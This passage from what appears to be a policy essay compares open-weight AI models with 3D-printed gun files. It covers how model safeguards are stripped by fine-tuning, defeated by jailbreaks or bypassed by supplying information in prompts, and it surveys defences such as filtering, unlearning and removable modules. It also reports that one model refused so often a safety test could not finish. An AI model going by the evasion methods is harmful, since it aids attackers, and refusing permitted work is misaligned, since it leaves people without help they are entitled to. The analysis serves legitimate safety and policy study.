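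Most users don't need to spend even that, because they can download a model that someone else has already stripped of its safeguards, whereas each switch converts only one pistol. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release.

### Models with little to strip

Some open-weight models hardly need their safeguards removed. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot had published the weights. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated company network. To measure what the closed US models could do, the testers had to use versions with some safeguards switched off, but Kimi K3 attempted the same work without any such change.

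The closed models averaged 76 percent on the exploit test, compared with 32 percent for Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But the public can use those closed models only with their safeguards on. The institutes called their assessment preliminary. It covered only cyber skills, so Kimi K3 may be more cautious about other subjects, such as biology.

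CAISI found similar gaps in GLM-5.2, which helped with exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did. It seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into complying), but that resistance offers little protection once people run the model themselves. In a separate test by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test.

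A ban on removing safeguards would do nothing about a model that never had effective ones. Measuring how hard safeguards are to remove would not help either if the model already does what an attacker asks, so regulators would have to look at what the model can do.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Some researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published a method called TAR, which simulates hostile fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model's weights to withstand it. They applied it to an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 and reported that the safeguards survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that slight changes to the attacks TAR's designers had tested could defeat the method.

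Another approach, called unlearning, tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested an unlearning method called MaxEnt on a model with 800 million weights. After hostile fine-tuning, the model recovered nearly all of the ability it appeared to have lost. The researchers concluded that MaxEnt teaches a model to suppress knowledge rather than removing it.

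### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model can't reveal information it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, tests this by filtering text about biological threats out of the training data, then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation required and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

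The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted the fine-tuning, withstanding it more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

That is a big improvement, but the attack was still cheap. By the usual approximation, it took 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, operations. A rented chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second could do that in less than nine hours for about $35. Finding the right text is harder, since 300 million tokens is roughly 225 million words. A person who can collect and judge that much specialist material probably needs the model's help less than an amateur does.

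The defence failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might. A filtered model can still read and reason, so it can use a dangerous paper that someone gives it. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who don't know what to look for. A more capable model might also use general science to work out some of the missing information.

Filtering training data probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave out research on making viruses more dangerous without affecting most users, but the programming knowledge that helps a model attack software also helps it write and repair software.

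Kimi K3 may be an accidental example of filtering. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests this could explain K3's weakness at exploits, because Anthropic's filters block advanced cyberattack requests, which would have kept such material out of the training data. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial.

### Removable modules

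Filtering takes the same knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Training a separate leading model for each group of users would avoid this but would be far too expensive. Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at the research company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic to develop an alternative called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules).

GRAM gives a model a small set of extra weights, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the software updates the virology module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes. Most of the virology knowledge therefore collects in the module, and deleting the module removes that knowledge. During training on ordinary text, the software occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it.

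In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model with 26 million weights on children's stories about 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. When they deleted different modules, it performed almost the same as five models they had trained separately on filtered data.

The second experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. The model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each subject. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the training data, and most of the lost ability stayed lost after hostile fine-tuning. The four modules can be kept or deleted in 16 combinations, so one training run could replace 16.

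GRAM also handled poorly labelled data better than filtering did. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training text, filtering treated unlabelled virology as ordinary text and let it through. GRAM kept all its modules on for the unlabelled text, and much of the sensitive knowledge still ended up in the right module.

In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the method appeared to work better as models grew, but this depends on how the researchers measured it. They compared each altered model with a complete model of the same size and recorded how far through training the complete model was when it predicted virology text equally well. Suppose that point is a tenth of the way through for both a small model trained on 1 billion tokens and a large one trained on 100 billion. The small altered model then matches a complete model after 100 million tokens, and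 the large one matches a complete model after 10 billion. The large model is still much better at predicting virology text, and the researchers caution that bigger models remain better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

The largest Chinese open-weight release of the first seven months of 2026, with 2.78 trillion weights, was more than 500 times the size of the largest GRAM model. The researchers have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, as a chatbot must. Their tests mostly measured how well models predict text, rather than how much they could help an attacker. A simpler method called LoRA, which adds the sensitive knowledge to a filtered model afterwards, did about as well in the main tests. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

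Before releasing a model's weights, a developer would have to delete the sensitive modules from the file, because users could easily reactivate a module that was only switched off. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved laboratories. Amodei's July statement for Anthropic mentioned modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But modular training probably shares filtering's main weakness, since someone could still put the missing information in a prompt.

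### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

A developer can also try converting its own model before releasing it. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for further safety testing. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber tasks that could cause harm, then compared the results with its closed model o3 and with other developers' open-weight models. It published the weights in August.

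*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. OpenAI accepted that the release might add some biological capability, but concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models.

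This kind of test is much more informative than counting refusals, because it measures the model an attacker would end up with. OpenAI's engineers also had more skill and better equipment than most attackers, so if they could not make the model dangerous, an amateur using the same methods probably couldn't either.

But failing to make a model dangerous doesn't prove that nobody can. A better method may appear after the release, and the result depends on which attacker the testers imitated. Zhang argues that developers should define the attacker in advance, including their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A test that imitates one person with $1,000 and a free week can't rule out that the model would help a well-funded laboratory.

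The biology test also had little room left to show which of the best models was more dangerous, because they were already within five points of the estimated score of human experts. And a high score doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through real laboratory work.

OpenAI's conclusion depended on what else was available, and every new release changes that. The opinion piece in Transformer criticises the company for relying on this changing standard without outside oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests, which is a reason to require the same test of every developer.

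### Should makers answer for conversion?

These conversions are foreseeable. Police had been recovering converted Glocks for years before California acted, and OpenAI tested hostile fine-tuning on its own model before releasing the weights. But the makers of most useful tools can foresee some misuse, and no general-purpose tool can be made impossible to convert. If developers had to pay for every harm done with an altered copy, their only safe choice would be not to publish capable models.

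AB 1127 suggests a narrower standard. It requires that a pistol not be easy to convert with household tools, but it doesn't require that conversion be impossible. That is reasonable because other designs exist, and Glock has since changed its own. Makers should therefore be held responsible for a cheap, foreseeable conversion if they had a workable way to make it harder or less harmful.

By this standard, a developer should not be liable just because someone removed a model's refusals, since nobody yet knows how to make refusals last once a model's weights are published. The developer should be responsible for the knowledge the model contained and for the decision to publish it. A developer that tested an altered version thoroughly and stayed within the limits for release would have a good defence if a new method later made the model dangerous, but one that skipped the test or published despite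 a bad result would not.

Filtering could become the equivalent of the safer pistol, at least for biology. It added little cost in the 6.9-billion-weight experiment, and few users would miss the material. Requiring it by law today would be premature, because nobody has shown publicly that it works as well in the largest open-weight models. Governments could pay to test that now. There is no comparable alternative design for cyberattacks, so the main safeguard is still the decision whether to publish a model's weights.

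The Connecticut judge's objection would also apply to a rule for models. If an unfiltered model is already available, requiring a filter on an equally capable one released a day later achieves little. Nobody can withdraw the older model, so a duty to filter would do the most good when applied to the first open-weight model to reach a new level of dangerous knowledge.

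## Gun design files on the internet

A rule on new models can't remove files that people have already downloaded. Governments faced the same problem with guns in 2013, when a Texas company published plans for a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. US officials got the company to take the files down within days, but copies stayed online and other people later published much better designs. American courts still haven't settled whether such files count as speech, and the question is also unsettled for model weights. Weights should be easier to control in one respect, because only a few dozen companies can train a leading AI model, while even a hobbyist can design a gun.

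### The Liberator pistol

Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, founded Defense Distributed to publish gun designs online. In early May 2013 the company posted the files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol. Fifteen of its sixteen parts were printed plastic, and the last was a nail used as the firing pin.

Two days later, the State Department told the company to remove ten sets of files while officials decided whether arms-export rules covered them. Those rules require a licence to send a foreigner technical plans for a weapon. The department argued that posting the plans on a public website might count as exporting them, because foreigners can visit the site.

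Defense Distributed complied with the department's letter, but that did not affect the copies already in circulation. People had downloaded the Liberator more than 100,000 times, according to Forbes, and some had put copies on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

The review took about two years. In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued. An appeals court refused in 2016 to suspend the restriction while the case continued. Nobody could undo publication if the government later won, whereas keeping the restriction would only delay the company if it later won. A judge asked to delay a release of model weights would face the same imbalance. The argument is weaker for files that are already public, and by 2016 the Liberator files had been on file-sharing sites for three years.

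### The settlement and the states' injunctions

In the summer of 2018 the State Department settled, agreeing to let the company publish and paying nearly $40,000 of the company's legal costs. The files went back online on 27 July. Eight states and Washington, DC, sued, and on 31 July Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the permission to publish. Pennsylvania's attorney general said more than 1,000 people had already downloaded plans for an AR-15 rifle. Other gun-rights groups then reposted the files on a site called Code Is Free Speech, and Facebook blocked links to it.

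Defense Distributed spent the next few months mailing the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards, according to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a later appeal ruling in the dispute. In 2019 Lasnik ruled that the settlement's change of policy was unlawful, partly because officials had not properly explained it.

The government then moved most ordinary guns from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's. The rule that made the change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), still controls posted files that are ready to load into a printer or machine tool and would produce a whole gun or its frame or receiver. The states sued again, and Lasnik again blocked the change for gun files. An appeals court reversed his decision in 2021 because Congress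 had barred courts from reviewing the change.

The company returned to the web in 2020. It now screens visitors and refuses anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

### Better designs and more printed guns

The Liberator was a poor weapon. Police in New South Wales, Australia, printed two in 2013, and one burst when they fired it. The designs that followed were far better, and most came from people with no connection to Defense Distributed. In 2020 a German designer who called himself JStark released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that people can build without any parts regulated by European law. The instructions include a method for making the barrel at home. Rebels in Myanmar have used the gun against the military government, and police in Europe and Australia have seized copies.

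American builders can take the easier option of printing only the frame and buying a factory-made barrel and slide. Police said Luigi Mangione was carrying a partly printed pistol and a printed silencer when they arrested him in December 2024 over the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson.

Counts of printed guns are incomplete because many police forces record them only as ghost guns. Everytown collected figures from 20 US police departments, which recovered about 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024. Officers may have become better at recognising them, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise. Printed guns are still a small share of the roughly half a million guns ATF traces each year.

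### What the takedowns stopped

For most of five years, the State Department stopped Defense Distributed, a well-known company, from openly offering its gun design files, and it probably deterred some law-abiding people from posting their own. Facebook's block made the files harder to come across by chance. New Jersey residents still can't get files from Defense Distributed without a licence, although they can get similar ones elsewhere.

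None of this stopped design work or kept the files from anyone prepared to search for them. Criminals rarely used printed guns in the years after 2013, more likely because the Liberator was a poor weapon than because of the takedown. Its files were available throughout, but it fired one shot and might burst, while an ordinary stolen pistol was better and easy to find. Printed guns spread once the designs and printers improved. No study has estimated how many more people would have made guns if the original files had stayed up.

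For open-weight models, the lesson is that a takedown matters less than whether somebody else can make the next version.

### Is functional code speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech. Publishers of gun files make an argument with four steps:

1. A design file gives people information.
2. Giving people information is speech.
3. A law against publishing it must therefore pass "strict scrutiny", which requires the law to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.
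4. A ban on files that are already widely available achieves too little to pass.

Opponents reply that a design file mainly operates a machine. The dispute began with encryption software, which the government's export rules once treated as a weapon. Those rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before he could publish an encryption program. In 1999 an appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one.

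The court relied on the difference between source code, which people write and can read, and object code, the translation a computer runs. Cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely and check each other's work, so the judges treated Bernstein's source code as expression. They did not decide whether object code could be speech. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding. Early in 2000 the government began letting people post encryption source code if they notified officials, which removed most of the reason for the lawsuit.

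Later courts disagreed about how far to extend the idea:

| Case | What the person wanted to publish | Did the court treat it as speech? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (1999) | Encryption source code | Yes, because of how cryptographers used it | Won, but the court withdrew the opinion |
| *Junger* (2000) | Encryption source code | Yes, as with all source code | Sent back to a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny |
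| *Corley* (2001) | A program that unlocks DVDs | Yes, between programmers | Lost under intermediate scrutiny |
| *Defense Distributed* (2026) | Files for printing guns | Undecided | Case dismissed |

Intermediate scrutiny is easier for a law to pass than strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden much more speech than it needs to. In *Corley*, the judges applied it because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc, rather than any information it conveyed to a reader. *The Open Weight Paradox* claims that courts have consistently protected code and that any restraint on its publication faces strict scrutiny, but *Junger* and *Corley* both point to intermediate scrutiny.

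*Corley* also counts against the last step of the publishers' argument, because the court upheld the law even though copies of the DVD program were widely available online. A law can serve an important interest without working perfectly, though a judge might reasonably want some evidence that it makes a difference.

### New Jersey's file law

In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or gun part. The law applies when the recipient is in New Jersey and isn't a licensed or registered manufacturer. Delaware has a similar law, California lets people sue over the distribution of such files, and some legislatures have considered regulating the printers.

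Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged New Jersey's law in court. On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, unanimously upheld the dismissal of their case. The court agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it doesn't cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. It said that a file isn't protected just because it can teach someone something, as nobody has a right to rob a bank to show someone how it's done.

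A court must look at what kind of code is involved, who uses it and how, its purpose and what it communicates. Defense Distributed's complaint didn't supply those facts. It listed file types and called them all expressive, without explaining which were ready to print or what ideas they conveyed. A lower court had offered the company a chance to add the missing details, but the company declined.

Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) presents the ruling as confirmation that states may regulate gun files. Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the loss largely to technicalities. The foundation is right that the court never decided whether gun files are speech. But the requirement to show how people actually use a file is more than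 a technicality, because it rules out the claim that all code is automatically protected. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) notes that the ruling may help technology companies, because it accepts that some code is protected.

The court refused a rehearing in April (Knapp 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when code is speech. The justices told New Jersey to respond (Edwards 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*), which suggests some interest but doesn't mean they will hear the case.

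The Third Circuit also rejected the argument that "may be used" is too vague. Whether a file can direct a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, and juries routinely decide such questions. The same words would work badly in a law on models, because almost any capable model "may be used" in a cyberattack. A legislature would need to specify a test and the score at which the law applies.

### Are model weights speech?

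Weights look more like object code than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the developer thinks, and most people who download them load them straight into a computer. Rozenshtein (2024) makes this argument in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

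Unlike a gun file, a language model produces words. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that such models are built from expression and imitate it, so they have a claim to the protection of strict scrutiny. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, replies that a model's output often isn't a message from any person. For example, ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. The second essay accepts that some laws on weights could still violate the First Amendment.

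Whether sharing model weights counts as speech probably depends on the use, as it does for other code. Researchers exchange weights to study how a model works and to check each other's results, much as cryptographers exchanged source code. A company that installs a model to sort invoices isn't communicating with anyone by doing so. Courts that follow *Corley* would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule that restricts a model because it can break into networks, and they could uphold it. A rule that restricted models because of the political views in their output would be much harder to defend.

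*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The recommendation is sensible because the judges in *Bernstein* objected to a licensing system that gave officials too much discretion and set no firm deadline. When a government licenses speech, courts generally expect clear criteria, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Developers would want the same things for commercial reasons, and a regulator that uses fixed tests could provide them with little loss of safety.

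### Export rules for published weights

US export law does not restrict most published material. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the Commerce Department's rules exempt software that is widely available to the public, partly out of respect for the First Amendment. The exemption does not cover ready-to-print gun files, so the government already has a model for controlling a narrow type of published file. Courts tend to defer to the government on export controls, although Cremean (2026) notes that open-source AI makes those decisions harder.

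In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule exempted open-weight models, along with closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The limit would therefore have risen whenever a better open-weight model appeared.

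The control covered a closed model built on an open-weight one only if the additional training took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and made up over a quarter of the total. A quarter of the total is a third of the original model's training compute, so this part resembled the EU's threshold for modified models. Like that threshold, it would have missed a fine-tune that used little compute.

Under the exemption, a developer could have published its weights for the whole world without a licence, but would have needed one to send them to a single customer in Brazil. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department's explanation that the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The word "currently" left room for a later change. The control never took full effect, because the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the whole framework and told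 officials not to enforce it.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. The history of gun files suggests that the best chance comes before publication, while the developer has the only copy. Afterwards, a government can still pressure the companies that host a model, or restrict the hardware needed to run it. It may also be able to control access to a model on a company's servers, as the Commerce Department tried to do with two closed Anthropic models in June 2026. But the Harvard Law Review essay says it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

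A licence for open weights would have to apply to everyone, since a public download can't exclude particular countries. Just Security, another publication on national security law, expects partial controls on open models to be easy to evade and to damage American influence. It prefers matching the method of release to each model's risk. Experience with gun files supports the prediction about evasion, since Defense Distributed turns away foreign visitors but a person in Berlin can get a better design from someone else.

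### Right-to-compute laws

Some US states are moving in the other direction. In April 2025 Montana passed a "right to compute" law, which protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. State and local authorities may restrict this only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The law also requires a risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has since offered other states a version of it.

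Gun-rights campaigners used the same method earlier. Louisiana voters amended their state constitution in 2012 to require strict scrutiny of gun restrictions, and Missouri voters did the same in 2014. Some campaigners also see the connection. Open Source Defense titled its newsletter on the subject "AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment".

The gun amendments changed less than their wording suggested. The supreme courts of both Missouri and Louisiana upheld bans on gun possession by people with felony convictions, finding that the bans passed even strict scrutiny. A rule against publishing models that fail a biological weapons test might likewise survive in Montana, because preventing an epidemic is plainly a compelling interest. A rule based only on training compute would be easier to challenge, because it would also restrict harmless models.

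A state law also cannot stop Congress from regulating. Montana tried in 2009 to exempt guns made and kept in the state from federal regulation, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that federal law prevailed. Right-to-compute laws therefore mainly limit state and city rules.

### Larger files and fewer makers

Gun design files and model weights can both be copied perfectly, and a single mirror site abroad can supply the whole world. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights spread around the world in minutes. Gun files and weights also have many lawful users, including hobbyists and researchers, so possessing the file is weak evidence of a person's intentions.

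The largest open-weight models can take days to download over a home connection. At 100 megabits per second, the Liberator pistol's files, which take up a few megabytes, download in under a second. A model with 2.78 trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 62 hours. Hosting is also expensive. If 1,000 people downloaded that model from a site that paid five cents per gigabyte sent, the bill would be about $139,000. BitTorrent spreads this cost among users, and compression reduces it, but an anonymous volunteer still can't host such a file as easily as a pistol design. Small image models and the add-ons used for deepfakes don't face this limit.

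Hardware also matters more for models than for printed guns. A cheap printer can make a gun frame overnight, but running the largest models takes rented or very expensive machines. A government that fails to remove a model's files from the internet may therefore still be able to limit who runs it.

The biggest difference between gun design files and open-weight models is how many people can make them. One skilled designer with a printer improved on the Liberator, and no government could have watched everyone who could do that. Only a few dozen companies can afford to train a leading model, so a rule that binds them could control new releases even if old ones remain available. The rule would not control fine-tuned versions, because anyone with a little money can make one from a released model.

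But most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so Beijing's decisions about releases matter at least as much as Washington's. The United States can limit the use of Chinese models at home. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, as Lawfare notes. But the United States can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model. Graham Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control. President Xi Jinping called for both in the same speech in July 2026. A week later, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Such restrictions could slow the release of capable weights more than any takedown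 order from an American court.

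## Printers, ammunition, chips and synthetic DNA

A government that can't stop people from sharing a file can still try to control what they need in order to do harm with it. New York and California passed laws in 2026 that may eventually require 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts, and California has checked ammunition buyers since 2019. The closest counterparts for AI are the chips used to train and run models and, for biological weapons, made-to-order DNA. DNA is the most promising of the four to control, because the seller can see from each order what the customer wants to make.

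### Printers that refuse a job

New York's governor signed the first 3D printer law on 27 May 2026, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, a trade-press article. The statute, New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), describes "blocking technology" that keeps a printer from starting a job until software has examined the design. The software must reject designs for guns, unfinished frames, other major components and conversion devices. The law also covers computer-controlled milling machines and others that cut shapes out of solid material, so switching to one does not avoid the requirement.

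The requirement takes effect only after several steps:

1. State officials convene a group of experts within 90 days of the law's effective date.
2. The experts have a year to recommend standards.
3. The state has nine months to turn the recommendations into rules.
4. One year after the rules, it becomes illegal to sell or deliver a printer without blocking technology.

If each step takes the full time allowed, the ban begins in the second half of 2029, about three years after the law takes effect. If the experts decide that blocking isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to issue any rules until they decide it is. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 396-EEEE* sets a penalty of $5,000 per product for gun companies that break the ban. The attorney general can seek a court order against other sellers and repayment of their proceeds. Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences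 can buy an unblocked printer if the attorney general approves.

California's AB 2047 became law in September 2026, but its sales ban depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology and whether that standard shows blocking is feasible. Once it finds such a standard, the department has 24 months to write rules, and the ban begins a year after that. If the department used all its time, the ban would start in July 2030 if it found a standard at its first check, or in 2032 if it found one in mid-2029. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

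Lawmakers removed three provisions from an earlier version of the bill: a fixed start date of December 2029, a state list of approved printers, and a criminal ban on disabling the blocking software in order to make guns. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that ASTM will never publish a standard because reliable detection is impossible, which would leave the law without effect. Everytown, which supported the bill, says that waiting for a standard is a way to limit disruption to legitimate users.

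Neither law makes people give up or modify printers they already own. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) notes California's exemption for existing machines. That leaves out many printers. A trade association estimates that there are more than 3 million worldwide, up from 30,000 in 2012 (ABC News, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, 2026). However, both bans apply to sales in general, with no explicit exception for an owner who sells a used printer.

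### Columbia's test of detection software

Stevenson's claim that detection can't work is too strong. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* tested four detection methods on designs for Glock conversion devices. The researchers disguised 28 designs by rotating them, adding small irregularities to the surface, rebuilding the surface or rearranging the file's data. They kept about 4,000 of the disguised files and 1,000 harmless ones for the final test.

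| Method | What it compares | Score | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric signature | How the shape would vibrate, like the overtones of a bell | 1.0000 | 107 ms |
| Image classifier | Pictures of the object from many angles | 0.9989 | 119 ms |
| 3D classifier | Points sampled from the surface | 0.9938 | 46 ms |
| File hash | An exact digital fingerprint of the file | 0.50 | 1 ms |

The score is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen device as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless object, so guessing would score 0.5. File hashes failed because any edit changes the hash, as it does with model files. The geometric signature missed only 2 devices and raised no false alarms. An earlier attempt, *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018), reached an error rate of 1.84 percent with a small image classifier.

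These results are impressive, but they don't show that a mandatory system would work. The detectors learned to recognise 28 known designs and disguised versions of them. The Columbia researchers say that an entirely new design would go undetected, and they tested only one kind of part. They also gave the detectors the complete 3D model, whereas a printer normally receives only movement instructions, which a program called a slicer produces from the model. Many slicers are open source, so a user could choose one that doesn't check for guns. A draft of AB 2047 addressed this by describing printers that accept instructions from only one approved slicer.

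False alarms could still be a problem. Even if a test produces no false alarms on 1,000 harmless files, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent. The researchers think a working system should stay below 0.01 percent. Suppose that 3 million printers each do one job a day and that one job in 100,000 is a gun part. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the software would block about 30 gun parts and 300 harmless objects a day. Ten of every eleven refusals would be mistakes, and nearly 4 percent of users would have a harmless job blocked each year.

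### Privacy, false alarms and evasion

Farrar points out in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that many gun parts resemble pipes, hooks and other ordinary objects. To catch unfamiliar gun designs, software would have to judge what a shape could do, and would probably block more of these ordinary objects than software that looks only for known designs.

The software also has to inspect every print job, including the great majority that have nothing to do with guns. EFF, a digital-rights group, worries that this will encourage companies to monitor what people print and tie them to one maker's software. It also expects pressure to extend the list of forbidden objects to items such as toys and replacement parts whose designs other companies claim to own. Checking files on the printer without reporting them to anyone would reduce the privacy problem, but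 the list would still need regular updates.

Determined gun makers will find ways around the software. An experienced gunsmith, for example, would use an older printer. Bill Decker, the head of the trade association that supplied the printer estimate, told the Associated Press that the laws are "not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print them elsewhere, though his association supports the legislation. Farrar makes the best argument for it, that even a small obstacle discourages people who would otherwise take the easy option. A 16-year-old with a new printer and a downloaded file for a pistol switch might well give up when the printer blocks the file.

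Blocking therefore suits conversion devices better than whole guns, because a switch is a small part with a limited range of shapes. For guns, it may be easier to control the parts that are hard to print, such as the factory-made barrels that many people add to a printed frame. California passed a law in 2025 that will require gun barrel sales to go through licensed dealers.

### Checking ammunition buyers

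Ammunition gets used up, so a check on its buyers can affect people who already own a gun. California voters approved such checks in 2016, and dealers began running them in July 2019. Buyers already in the state's gun records pay $5 for a quick check against those records, while others pay $19 for a fuller one, according to California Insider's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on California’s Background Check to Buy Ammunition*. The Firearm Blog's *California's Ammunition Background Check Law Gets Second Life* reports that sellers can't ship ammunition directly to a buyer's home, and that residents must go through a dealer to bring home ammunition they bought in another state.

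California's ammunition background checks have turned away many more eligible buyers than barred ones. State figures published by the Sacramento Bee show 345,547 checks from July to November 2019. The checks stopped 101 people legally barred from having ammunition. They also rejected about 62,000 other purchases, nearly one in five, mostly because the buyer's details were missing from the state's records or didn't match them, for example after a change of address.

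The error rate later fell. In the first half of 2023 the state ran about 538,000 standard checks and rejected 11 percent, roughly 58,000. Only 141 buyers were actually barred, about one for every 400 rejections. Nearly all the others were probably eligible, although the state didn't confirm this in each case. Rejected buyers could correct their records or pay for the fuller check and try again.

The checks may be useful even though they find few barred buyers. George Tita and colleagues examined ammunition sales in Los Angeles in 2004, when shops recorded buyers' names but didn't check them. About 2.6 percent of the buyers had a felony conviction or another condition that barred them, and in two months they bought some 10,000 rounds. In 2023 barred buyers accounted for about 0.03 percent of checks, nearly a hundred times less. The two figures cover different places, and one counts people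 while the other counts checks, but the difference is large enough to suggest that barred people had mostly stopped going to shops. Some may have gone without ammunition. Others may have asked a friend to buy it, which they would rarely need to do because a box of 50 rounds would last most criminals a long time.

The checks may not survive in court. A trial judge blocked them in 2020 and again in 2024, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with him in July 2025. That December the court set aside the panel's ruling and agreed to rehear the case, as Bloomberg Law's *Full 9th Cir. to Rehear California Ammo Background Check Suit* (2025) reported. Eleven judges heard it in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *California’s Ammo Background Check Law Divides Appeals Court* (2026), they focused on a footnote in *Bruen* where the Supreme Court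 accepted licences with fixed conditions but added that long waits or high fees could still make such a system unconstitutional. The panel had held that the footnote doesn't settle the question for ammunition checks. The checks have stayed in force during the appeal.

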